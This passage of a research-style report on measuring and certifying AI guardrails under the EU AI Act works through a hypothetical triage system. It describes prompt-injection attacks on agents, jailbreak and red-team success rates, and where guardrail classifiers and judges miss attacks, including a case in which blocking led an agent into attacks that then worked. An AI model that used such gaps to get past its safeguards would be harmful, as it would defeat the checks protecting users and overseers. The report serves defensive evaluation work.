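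Low limits are harder to establish for individual hazards, which Article 9 requires the provider to judge separately. If only 10 of the violations involve chest pain, the company can't establish a limit below 1/11, or about 9%, for that hazard. A random sample would need about 99,000 drafts to contain 99 such violations. If one draft in 20 concerns chest pain, reviewing only those drafts would cut the sample to about 5,000. Nessler and colleagues allow this targeted sampling if the provider can justify it mathematically. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets separate limits for different parts of an AI agent's commands, pools the high-risk parts that can't be certified individually. Pooling makes the test feasible but could hide a hazard that is much worse than the others.

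The choice of which cases to count matters as much as the limit. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate mobile phones and gives the example of a user who allows no more than 1% of autonomous actions to be harmful. The 1% is a share of all autonomous actions, not just of the harmful ones the agent attempts. A similar limit for the triage system would allow violations in 1% of all drafts, or 5,000 a year. Without a guardrail, 2% of the system's drafts contain a violation, so a guardrail that missed half of all violations would meet the limit.

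The guarantee also holds only on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines growths in images of the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the share of each growth missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual divisions must have exceeded 10%. A provider has only one calibration sample and may want more assurance about that sample. To be 90% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%, it would need to test the guardrail on 230 violations and find no misses.

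### What certified limits cost

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, aimed for 90% confidence of this kind. They used general-purpose language models as guardrails that answer only "block" or "allow". Because these guardrails give no score to adjust, they searched for written instructions that kept the miss rate below a limit set in advance and blocked as few legitimate items as possible. They tested limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on two collections of prompt injections, which are instructions that try to hijack a model. One of their two search methods found instructions it could certify in all 12 combinations of model, collection and limit, and the other did so in 8. Every certified guardrail stayed within its limit on fresh test data.

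On the harder collection, one certified guardrail passed 86% of legitimate items under the 30% limit but only 58% under the strictest limit, 10%. A newer model passed 89% and 78% respectively. A 10% limit is still ten times looser than the 1% limit in the triage example, and few hospitals would accept a filter that stopped more than a fifth of good drafts.

A provider can use the same mathematics to limit false blocks, but the guardrail may then miss more harmful content. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied such a limit to a Claude model that screened emails. The false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, while the share of harmful emails missed rose from 6.2% to 12.5%.

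Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the least output that any method must withhold. If a model is wrong on a share μ of cases and the limit for the answers it gives is α, it must withhold at least

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

One model had a 24% error rate when picking out names in news text. To meet a 10% limit, it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, even if it could spot every bad one. Triage drafts are wrong much less often, so the system would have to withhold only 1.9% of them, at minimum, to bring violations down from 2% to 0.1% of the drafts that nurses see. Any withholding beyond that comes from the filter's failure to tell good drafts from bad ones.

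### Formal verification

Sampling can't rule out failures that don't appear in the sample. Formal verification tries to rule out such failures by proving that a system behaves correctly over a whole region of possible inputs. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied it to guardrail classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They couldn't define a region of sentences with similar meanings, so they worked with the list of numbers that a classifier computes from a text just before its final decision.

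They ran 10,000 toxic statements from a public dataset, ToxiGen, through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. The last step of the classifier turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score, as a linear probe does, so the lowest sum anywhere in the box is easy to find:

lowest sum = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Here wᵢ is a weight, lᵢ and uᵢ are the edges of the box in that dimension, and b is a constant. Suppose the box has two dimensions. The first runs from 1 to 3 with a weight of 2, the second runs from 0 to 2 with a weight of −1, and b is 0.5. The lowest sum is 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a score of about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag every point in the box, including points that no test reached.

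The researchers trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box failed at both thresholds they tried, whether they drew one large box or several smaller ones. They conclude that none of the classifiers offers a strict safety guarantee.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a box around 10,000 harmful examples fails as soon as the classifier misses one of them, and some scored below 0.07. To that extent, the proof only confirms ordinary misses that a test had already found. Some boxes also contained harmless text. The single box for GPT-2 had a precision of only 56% on new examples, so even an ideal classifier should have failed there.

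Kezins and colleagues also modelled the harmful points as bell-shaped clusters and calculated what share of each modelled distribution lay above the threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but the classifier then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless examples. The Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful examples in an ordinary test, so its 80% may reflect poorly fitted bell curves, which in Llama's case ignored correlations between the points' coordinates.

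The method examines only the last step of the classifier. It can't show which sentences lead to a given point, and it covers only the kinds of harm in the original examples. For now it would do little to help the triage company meet Article 9(8). A sampling test at least estimates how often the guardrail will fail on real patients.

### Objections and replies

Any published limit gives companies a reason to design their systems to pass the test. Nessler and colleagues accept this and so reject fixed test sets for certification, since information about a commercially important set will sooner or later end up in training. They want fresh random cases, which are expensive to review. If a doctor takes three minutes per draft, reviewing 4,950 drafts takes about 250 hours, and the company would have to repeat the work for every significant update. Jawad and colleagues offer a partial alternative,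 in which the developer can check new versions against a protected dataset but receives only limited information about the results. The checks stop once the developer has used up a fixed allowance.

A company could also make the test easier by defining the population narrowly, for example by leaving out patients who need an interpreter. Under the approach of Nessler and colleagues, users could see that definition, so a hospital would know that the stated miss rate didn't apply to those patients. It couldn't learn this from a vague promise of "representative" data.

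*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) raises the more basic concern that engineers lack adequate mathematical models of how AI systems behave, and adequate criteria for deciding whether tests have covered enough of that behaviour. They have both for conventional systems. Random sampling partly avoids the problem, because it can estimate an average failure rate without covering every kind of behaviour. But it reveals little about the worst case, such as a rare and deadly condition that the guardrail always misses.

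Another objection is that fundamental rights cannot be expressed as a failure rate. Advocates reply that some rights have measurable parts. Nessler and colleagues argue that developers can test for discrimination statistically, and that this works better than rules about training data because a balanced training set doesn't guarantee a fair model. If the triage guardrail missed 1% of violations for men and 6% for women, a separate limit for each group would expose a difference that an overall average might hide. This reply is convincing for unequal error rates but doesn't fully cover rights such as dignity or privacy. Schweighofer and colleagues seem to accept this, since their catalogue treats ethics and data privacy separately from performance and begins with the question of whether anyone should build the system at all.

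The hardest objection to answer is that future cases may not resemble the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit weakens as the two populations move apart:

expected loss ≤ α + B × (sum of the differences between each calibration case and the new case)

Each difference is the largest gap between any event's probabilities in the two populations. If it were 0.001 for each of 99 cases, the guaranteed limit would rise from 1% to 10.9%, although the actual miss rate might rise much less. Kotte tested calibrated systems on new datasets where the models' error rates exceeded the limit, and the systems broke the limit in 14 of 16 tests. A monitor given the correct answer for every case rightly certified none of the 16. The triage company could run a similar monitor, but only if doctors kept reviewing drafts after the launch. If the company knows how the mix of patients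 has changed, for instance because a new hospital treats more elderly people, it can also reweight the calibration cases to match.

Reweighting doesn't help against attackers, because they search for cases missing from the sample. Nessler and colleagues concede that a test on random prompts does not predict how well a system will withstand attack. Angelopoulos and colleagues can extend their guarantee to manipulated inputs, but only to kinds of manipulation the provider specified beforehand. In one of Jawad and colleagues' experiments, attackers could make up to 100 attempts per item. The guardrail certified at 10% still missed no more than 7%, while one tuned only for average performance missed 80%. This result is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, and a different attack might have succeeded more often.

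A numerical limit therefore suits the triage system better than a system that ranks job applicants, because some applicants may hide instructions in their CVs. The recruitment firm could set a limit for ordinary applications in the same way, but it would need separate evidence about deliberate attacks.

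## How guardrails are tested and what the tests find

The triage company needs a set of test cases to show that its guardrail meets a numerical limit, or even to choose between two guardrails. Researchers have published dozens of these sets, and the miss rates they report range from about 4% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what a guardrail has to catch in each test.

### Making a test

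The tester first writes the policy as rules that a reader can apply. For each rule, they collect cases that break it and legitimate cases that closely resemble them. In the triage example, one draft might order an electrocardiogram for new chest pain "within the hour", which violates the protocol, and the matching legitimate draft might order one "within ten minutes". If every violation concerned chest pain and every legitimate draft concerned a sprained ankle, a filter that blocked all mentions of chest pain would get a perfect score.

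In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made pairs of this kind from more than 1,000 rules, which they extracted from over 150 policy documents, such as platform rules and guidance on AI in finance. They prompted language models with weak safety training to write text that broke each rule, followed by a compliant version on the same topic. The dataset has more than 100,000 cases.

Each case also needs a label. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, left borderline requests out of their main set, and two authors approved every request in it. This makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier than real traffic. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, had three language models vote on each label and brought in people only when no model in the majority could support its answer with an exact quotation. This is much faster, but the labels may contain mistakes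 that the models share.

Finally, the tester runs the guardrail and counts its misses and false blocks. These counts can depend on how the tester treats intermediate labels. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe, and *PGuard* (2026) counts that label as unsafe. Counting it as safe would give the same model more misses and fewer false blocks.

### What a single score can hide

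Because accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare, many researchers report the F1 score instead. It combines precision, the share of blocked items that really are violations, with recall, the share of violations caught (100% minus the miss rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The triage guardrail has a precision of 38% (180 of 474) and a recall of 90%, so its F1 is 53%. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad drafts, the same guardrail would have a precision of 97% and an F1 of 93%, with the same error rates. Published tests often contain about as many violations as legitimate cases, so their F1 scores are much higher than the same guardrails would get in a hospital.

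F1 also gives one miss the same weight as one false block. In Kang and colleagues' test on human resources rules at service companies, the guardrail MDJudge 2 had an F1 of 80.4% and missed 29% of violations, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had an F1 of 80.1% and missed only 11%. The scores imply that Granite Guardian also blocked roughly a third of the safe cases, compared with about 5% for MDJudge 2. The F1 scores are nearly equal, so they don't help a buyer choose between fewer misses and fewer false blocks.

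On a test where half the items should be blocked, a filter that blocks everything gets an F1 of 67%, so scores around that level are much worse than they look.

If a guardrail gives scores, the tester can try every threshold and plot the share of violations caught against the false-block rate. A common summary of this curve is the area under it (AUC), which equals the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random legitimate case. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, compared 23 models as guardrails for AI agents, which are models that act through tool calls. Three of the guardrails had AUCs of about 0.81, but their curves differed visibly where false blocks were rare, the part of the curve a hospital would care about most.

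### A chat filter on an agent's actions

Ray's study, from July 2026, also shows that a good result on one kind of violation can carry over badly to another. One of its two tests of Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's filter for harmful content in chats, used 60 tool calls that Ray had collected, covering rules on matters such as payments and private data. Llama Guard flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the legitimate calls.

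The other test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Llama Guard missed 46% of 35 planted instructions, three times its miss rate on the first test. It wrongly blocked 10% of 97 ordinary user requests, almost the same rate as on the first test.

Ray's explanation is that Llama Guard learned to recognise harmful content, which planted instructions often don't contain. For example, a request to forward a file is ordinary if it comes from the user but a violation if it comes from a stranger's email.

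That also means the second test was partly unfair. Llama Guard received only the text of each instruction, not its source, so some of the misses were probably unavoidable. Ray tested the effect of this information with 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted data in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both cases the same rating in the rest, so more context helps only if the guardrail can use it.

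Ray concludes that "a guardrail's reach is its discrimination on *your* violation class". Discrimination here means how well the scores separate violations from legitimate cases. A classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, makes the claim precise. For each score *s*, compare how common it is in the two groups:

L(s) = probability of s among violations ÷ probability of s among legitimate cases

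For any chosen miss rate, blocking the cases with the highest values of L gives the fewest false blocks possible with the same information. If the triage company wants at most 5% misses and 10% false blocks, it must first check whether the guardrail can achieve those rates on triage drafts, because it can't infer this from a curve measured on weapons questions or hate speech.

Ray then used conformal risk control to set thresholds for a miss rate of at most 5%, calibrating on about half of the 35 violations. That was too few, so all 23 models had to block everything. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests.

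All of these tests used fixed lists of cases. A working agent reacts when a guardrail blocks it, so Ray also ran 949 simulated tasks with and without guardrails:

| Guardrail | Successful attacks | Share of actions blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, looser threshold | 30 | 12% | 24% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, stricter threshold | 4 | 78% | 18% |

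The looser guardrail's effect could be due to chance. The stricter one clearly worked, but mostly by stopping the agent from doing much. It blocked 85% of the actions on one group of office tasks, even though no attack succeeded on those tasks.

When Ray reran 389 of the tasks, five attacks succeeded only with the stricter guardrail switched on. Blocking one action had sent the agent down a different path, where an attack worked. If the triage system asks its model to rewrite blocked drafts, the company should therefore test the model and guardrail together.

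### Sector rules and the AI Act

Kang and colleagues found equally large differences between policies. They ran 19 guardrails on rules from eight fields, and drew one group of rules from the AI Act. The table gives the miss rates of five guardrails:

| Guardrail | AI Act | Human resources (service companies) | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 21% | 11% | 14% | 26% | 10% |
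| WildGuard | 27% | 28% | 23% | 36% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 47% | 61% | 17% | 13% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 96% | 76% | 39% | 34% | 24% |
| Azure Content Safety | 99% | 97% | 100% | nearly 100% | 98% |

Using the newest version of a guardrail does not guarantee better detection. Llama Guard 4 came out a year after Llama Guard 2 and missed about twice as many violations of the AI Act rules. The series did improve on the rules of Instagram, which Meta owns, from an average F1 of 29% for the first version to 61% for the fourth.

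Some of the low miss rates are also less impressive because the guardrails block many safe cases. Llama Guard 2's F1 was 65% in finance and 62% in law, slightly below what it would have scored by blocking everything. Granite Guardian had the best F1 on the AI Act rules, but its 68% was barely above the score for blocking everything, which implies that it blocked around half of the safe cases.

The AI Act cases cover banned practices, such as subliminal manipulation, and less strictly regulated matters, such as bias in insurance. They test whether a guardrail can recognise text that breaks rules drawn from the Act. A perfect score wouldn't show that a product containing the guardrail complies with Articles 9 and 15, which concern the risks and performance of the whole system.

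Most of the guardrails were set to let doubtful cases through. On social media rules, an average of 70% of the content they flagged was a real violation, but they missed 52% of violations. Deliberate attacks changed the ranking again. When Kang and colleagues altered violations that five of the strongest guardrails had all caught, WildGuard missed 20% of them and Granite Guardian 5B missed 93%.

### Prompts, reasoning and answers

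Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contain harmful material even when the answer is a refusal. Wu and colleagues collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe, and gave them to four reasoning models. Two of the models had their refusal behaviour removed so that the test would include plenty of harmful answers. They then ran 18 guardrails on 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer.

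They singled out these guardrails for the best balance between the two errors:

| Text checked | Guardrail | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | PolyGuard 8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Final answer | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |

This PolyGuard is a filter for 17 languages and is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' benchmark. If YuFeng-XGuard had the same error rates on the 10,000 triage drafts, it would miss about 21 violations, one more than the invented guardrail, and stop about 1,450 good drafts instead of 294.

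Most of the guardrails did worst at judging reasoning. Their average F1 was 76% on prompts, 71% on answers and 66% on reasoning. On one type of disguised request, PolyGuard's F1 for reasoning fell from 83% to 15%. A hospital that shows nurses the model's reasoning would therefore need to measure the guardrail's errors on that reasoning separately.

Wu and colleagues also compared some guardrails' explanations of their decisions with the passages that justified each label, and the best overlap was only 15%. The measure counts shared words, so a correct explanation that uses different words can score low, but a score this low is still a reason to check the explanations before relying on them.

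Language made a smaller difference than policy. Nearly all the guardrails did better in Chinese than in English. PolyGuard's F1 on prompts, for instance, was 93% in Chinese and 91% in English. The researchers sampled the two sets of prompts separately, so the Chinese ones may have been easier. Both languages are also very common in training data. The EU has 24 official languages, and a company selling a triage system in Estonia or Malta couldn't assume that the gap would be as small for Estonian or Maltese.

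### Violations that depend on earlier steps

A guardrail that checks one action at a time cannot detect some violations. For example, an online shop's agent might be allowed to publish a promotion only if a manager has approved it. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 office tasks with violations of this kind. Each is paired with a legitimate task that ends in exactly the same action, so a guardrail can tell them apart only by working out what happened earlier.

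They use the term "residual risk" for the violations that a guardrail leaves in place:

residual risk = risky tasks in which a violation remains ÷ all risky tasks

This is a miss rate, not residual risk in the AI Act's sense, because it ignores severity.

The table compares the 100 tasks with 24 others in which the final action itself reveals the violation:

| Guardrail | Violations left when the action reveals them | Violations left when they depend on earlier steps |
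|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Keyword filter | 92% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 100% |
| Fixed rules for each step | 76% | 100% |
| Language model judging the current action | 25% | 67% |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the sequence of steps | 17% | 39% |

The agent still completed at least 94% of the legitimate tasks with each of these guardrails, so none of the results came from blocking nearly everything.

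Cong and colleagues also built an auditor, a language model that first lists relevant facts, such as approvals and recipients, and then judges the action. It caught 96% of the violations that depend on earlier steps and wrongly flagged 6% of the twins. An evaluator that saw only the final action caught 9% of the violations, largely because the researchers had designed the tasks to look harmless at that point. The 96% is more informative, although the same auditor also decided which violations the other guardrails had left in place. Its verdicts agreed closely with two human annotators' verdicts.

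The researchers then applied the auditor to four weeks of records from a real company's marketing agent. By the usual measure, which counts only outcomes, 8% of the risky workflows ended in a violation. The auditor's estimate of the residual risk was 61%. Much of the difference came from actions that would have broken a rule but had not yet done harm, such as a campaign draft that contained internal prices and was waiting to be sent.

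In triage, "this patient can wait" is good advice for a sprained ankle but could be fatal for a heart attack. A guardrail that checks only the model's draft can't distinguish the two cases, so it also needs the nurse's entry and perhaps earlier notes on the same patient.

### The best current results

Waibl and colleagues, none of whom sells guardrails, ran the broadest independent comparison, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. In clear-cut cases, the best systems caught 93% to 96% of violations and rarely blocked harmless content. Dedicated guardrails did as well as leading general-purpose models instructed to act as filters, and were about five times faster. The comparison excludes filters that developers use only on their own models, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++.

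The ranking changed with the task. General-purpose models were better at spotting attempts to trick a model into answering forbidden questions, while two dedicated detectors were best at spotting planted instructions. *UniGuard* (2026) accordingly uses different guardrails for comparison on chats, agents and written policies. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) does not compare its own guardrail with several well-known ones because their categories of harm differ too much.

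Islam and colleagues isolated the effect of training data by training the same guardrail design separately on three public datasets. When tested on WildGuardMix, the version trained on that dataset had an F1 score of 89%, and the version trained on ToxicChat, a collection of real chats, had 74%. When tested on ToxicChat, the ToxicChat version had 84% and the WildGuardMix version had 69%. Buyers may therefore greatly overestimate a guardrail's performance if its developer reports only tests on data similar to the training data.

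Written policies are even harder for models to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a policy of about 20 rules and a conversation, and asked which rules the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models tested, named exactly the right rules in 54% of cases. This fell to 35% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and to 13% when the policy used invented concepts. The scoring is stricter than a test of blocking alone, because one wrong rule makes the whole answer wrong, while a guardrail can still block a bad draft for the wrong reason. But hospital protocols are full of exceptions, so the drop from 54% to 35% is a bad sign for a company that hopes to paste one in and rely on the result.

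### Tests of wrongful blocking

Ordinary legitimate requests are easy to tell from violations, so researchers also write harmless ones that look dangerous. The test set XSTest, for example, includes some with alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user asking how to "kill" a computer process. The guardrail in that paper wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

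Llama Guard did better in another test. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that it wrongly blocked 11 of 805 everyday requests (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 requests (2.2%) from OR-Bench, a set designed to provoke needless refusals. Two other guardrails blocked at most 3 of the 1,805 requests. The paper attributes this to their more permissive rules, which also let more attacks through.

The share of harmless requests that go unanswered can be much higher when each one closely matches a harmful request. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested 100 such requests and counted every one that got no answer, whether a filter or the model refused it. The model alone refused 8%. With a guard model added, 26% got no answer, so the guard model accounted for up to 18 percentage points. An instruction reminding the model to refuse harmful requests raised the total to 39%, although it blocked nothing itself.

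A hospital's legitimate drafts may resemble its violations even more closely, since a safe draft and an unsafe one can differ by one number. The triage company would therefore learn little about its false-block rate by testing on everyday chat requests.

### Few tests cover high-risk tasks

Hardly any of this work uses tasks that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Waibl and colleagues based part of their list of harms on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which falls under a different chapter of the Act. They also didn't check whether harmful answers were factually correct, because they think a guardrail's job is to recognise harmful intent and types of content. The triage guardrail, by contrast, has well-intentioned users and must find medical mistakes in polite, helpful text.

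Kang and colleagues come closer with their rules on human resources and education, two fields in which the Act lists high-risk uses. Their cases cover problems such as workplace misconduct and student cheating. A guardrail could detect all of these and still miss a hiring system's unfair ranking of two qualified applicants. Wu and colleagues include reckless advice on medicine, law and finance among their nine categories of risk, but they don't compare that advice with any hospital's protocol.

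The triage company will therefore have to build most of its own test. It could ask doctors to write matched drafts for every rule in the protocol, including the exceptions, and to add real drafts from each hospital and language it plans to sell in.

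## What a measured violation rate shows

Once the triage company has built its test, it can easily count the misses. The count covers only the cases in the test, but hospitals want to know how the system will perform on future patients. How useful the count is for predicting that depends on what the company divides it by, how many separate cases the test contains, who judged them and whether the system has changed since.

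### Four denominators

In the invented sample of 10,000 drafts, 20 violations got past the guardrail. Suppose the company also pays 50 testers to try to make the system give dangerous advice. Each tester makes 1,000 attempts, and five testers succeed once each.

| Failures divided by | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 20 of 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Drafts that violate the protocol | 20 of 200 | 10% |
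| Attack attempts | 5 of 50,000 | 0.01% |
| Determined attackers | 5 of 50 | 10% |

All four rates describe the same product. A hospital that wants to know how many bad drafts its nurses will see needs the rate per draft. A company choosing between two guardrails needs the rate per violation, because the rate per draft also depends on the model. The rate per attacker matters most for products whose users have a reason to cheat, such as recruitment software. The rate per attempt partly measures how efficiently the attackers worked. If the testers had skipped half their failed attempts, this rate would have nearly doubled with no change in the product.

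A red-team count is not a probability of failure in use. Testers of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. This doesn't mean that one in 198,000 ordinary requests gets through, because the testers were not a sample of ordinary users and many of their queries were probably variations on ideas that had already failed. Once someone finds a method that works, it will probably keep working until the developer fixes the weakness.

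Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken attack success rates to survival rates in medical trials. Doctors wouldn't compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, but red-teaming researchers often make a similar mistake. One team may count a single try at each harmful goal, while another counts the best of many. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is useful only as an estimate of a quantity the researchers have defined. The definition has to cover what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue, what conditions they work under and how the researchers combine several tries at the same goal. If two studies differ on any of these, a method with a 65% success rate isn't necessarily better than one with 40%, however large the samples.

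### Sampling error

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested a guardrail that has to distinguish violations from legitimate questions about Chinese law and company compliance, such as whether an act is a crime. On 607 prompts that were not in the training data, the guardrail missed 6 of 369 violations (1.6%) and wrongly blocked 1 of 238 legitimate prompts (0.4%).

A test on another 369 violations of the same kind would probably produce a different number of misses. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, which here is about 0.6% to 3.5%. If the true rate were 3.5%, we would expect 13 misses, and a test would produce six or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.6%, we would expect about two misses, and six or more would be just as unusual. For false blocks, Chen gives an interval of 0.07% to 2.34%, so the upper end is more than 30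 times the lower.

The triage guardrail's 20 misses in 200 violations give an interval of about 6% to 15% for its miss rate. A small sample can reveal a serious fault, but showing that a failure is rare takes far more cases. If the guardrail missed 8 of 10 violations that concerned chest pain, the interval would be 44% to 97%, and a hospital would not need a larger test to reject it.

When a test finds no failures at all, the upper limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. With *n* independent trials and a true rate *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

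p ≈ 3/n

Chen also ran the complete system live on 130 prompts and measured a false-block rate of 0%. Only 48 of those were legitimate, so the upper limit on the true rate is about 6%. In an offline test with the same threshold, the system blocked 2.5% of 238 legitimate prompts. At that rate, a test on 48 legitimate prompts would show no false blocks about 29% of the time, so the 0% is very weak evidence that the live system did better.

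By the same rule, showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one. The amount of work depends on whether the rate is measured per draft or per violation. To show a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 drafts, doctors would have to review 30,000 drafts, which takes 1,500 hours at three minutes each. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 violations, they would need 30,000 violations. With violations in 2% of drafts, finding that many would mean reviewing 1.5 million drafts, or three years of the system's output.

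A confidence interval applies only to cases like those tested. Chen also tried the guardrail on 2,100 questions from SafetyBench-ZH, a Chinese benchmark that covers offensive language, mental health and other topics. The published counts imply that the version with the 1.6% miss rate missed 527 of 694 unsafe items, or 76%. The comparison is a little harsh, because Chen converted the benchmark's multiple-choice questions into safe-or-unsafe decisions. Adding 458 more general examples to the training data cut the miss rate only to 66%. The interval of 0.6% to 3.5% was fair for prompts like those in the first test, but a buyer who applied it to different prompts could have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of more than 20.

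### Related test cases

These formulas also assume the cases are independent. Testers often write one violation and then reword or translate it to produce many versions. A filter that catches one version will probably catch most of the others, so each version adds less information than a new case would. Chen removed prompts whose text matched exactly, but this would not remove different wordings of the same question.

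*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here *m* is the number of cases in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all members of a family pass or fail together. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases.

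Suppose the triage company has 3,000 test prompts in 100 families of 30, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 29 = 9.7, so the prompts provide about as much information as 309 independent ones. If the guardrail caught all 3,000, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.1% under the simple rule but about 1% after correcting for the correlation. With no misses, the company can't estimate the correlation from the test itself and has to use a cautious value from earlier tests.

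New scenarios are a much better use of the doctors' time than new wordings. With the same correlation, 3,000 prompts in 1,000 families of three would estimate the violation rate as precisely as 1,875 independent prompts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests that ask several questions about one text or the same question in several languages. These use the data to estimate how correlation between related questions affects the uncertainty. Clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small. To correct for this, the paper resamples whole questions, with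 all their paraphrases, when estimating the uncertainty.

These corrections need a reasonable number of families. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. A company that tests in three hospitals has only three clusters for predicting performance in a fourth, even if it has reviewed 30,000 drafts, because drafts from one hospital share a protocol, a patient population and a style of note-taking.

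### Errors by the judge

Because doctors' time is expensive, a company may ask a language model to decide which drafts break the protocol. The judge makes both kinds of error too. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good drafts that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for these errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

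true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags violations in 2% of the drafts that nurses see. The corrected violation rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.89, or about 1.1%. Of 10,000 drafts, about 112 would contain real violations. The judge would flag 101 of these and 99 of the 9,888 good drafts, so nearly half of the 200 flagged drafts would be false positives.

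When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. At 99.5% the corrected rate would be 1.7%, and at 98% it would be zero. The company has to estimate the specificity from drafts that doctors have also reviewed, so that estimate has its own sampling error. If the doctors checked the judge on 100 violations and 1,000 good drafts, the interval that Lee and colleagues derive would run from about 0.3% to 1.8%, and uncertainty about the specificity would account for more than four-fifths of the variance. Checking the judge on more good drafts would narrow the interval much more than having the judge review more output. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot sample to decide how many cases of each kind to label.

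Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same quantities to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. If the triage company's limit is 1%, this judge should flag

0.01 + (0.90 − 0.01) × 0.01 = 0.0189

or 1.89% of drafts when the true rate is exactly at the limit. The company must then allow for sampling error. With 10,000 judged drafts and a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a bad system, the judge would have to flag fewer than about 1.67% if the company knew the judge's error rates exactly. With error rates estimated from the doctors' 1,100 drafts, the threshold falls to about 1.33%. A perfect system would still have a flag rate of about 1%, so there is little room left to pass. Feng and colleagues found a large cost of this kind in their experiments and show that, with a poor enough judge, the company would do better to rely on the doctors' labels alone.

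Some judges are too inaccurate to measure a rare failure. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. A judge with those error rates is good enough for common events, but if it flagged 2% of drafts, the corrected rate would be −1.4%, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction formula also becomes unstable as the judge gets closer to guessing, because the denominator approaches zero.

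The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the test as in the sample the doctors checked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) casts doubt on this for red-teaming. It compared the labels of four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from attacks on four models. With harmful and harmless outputs in equal numbers, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject. The judges would look better on a random sample, because this one contained only outputs that another automated judge had flagged, which left out the easy refusals. Even so, a company shouldn't apply error rates measured on ordinary drafts to attacks.

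### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a guardrail, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

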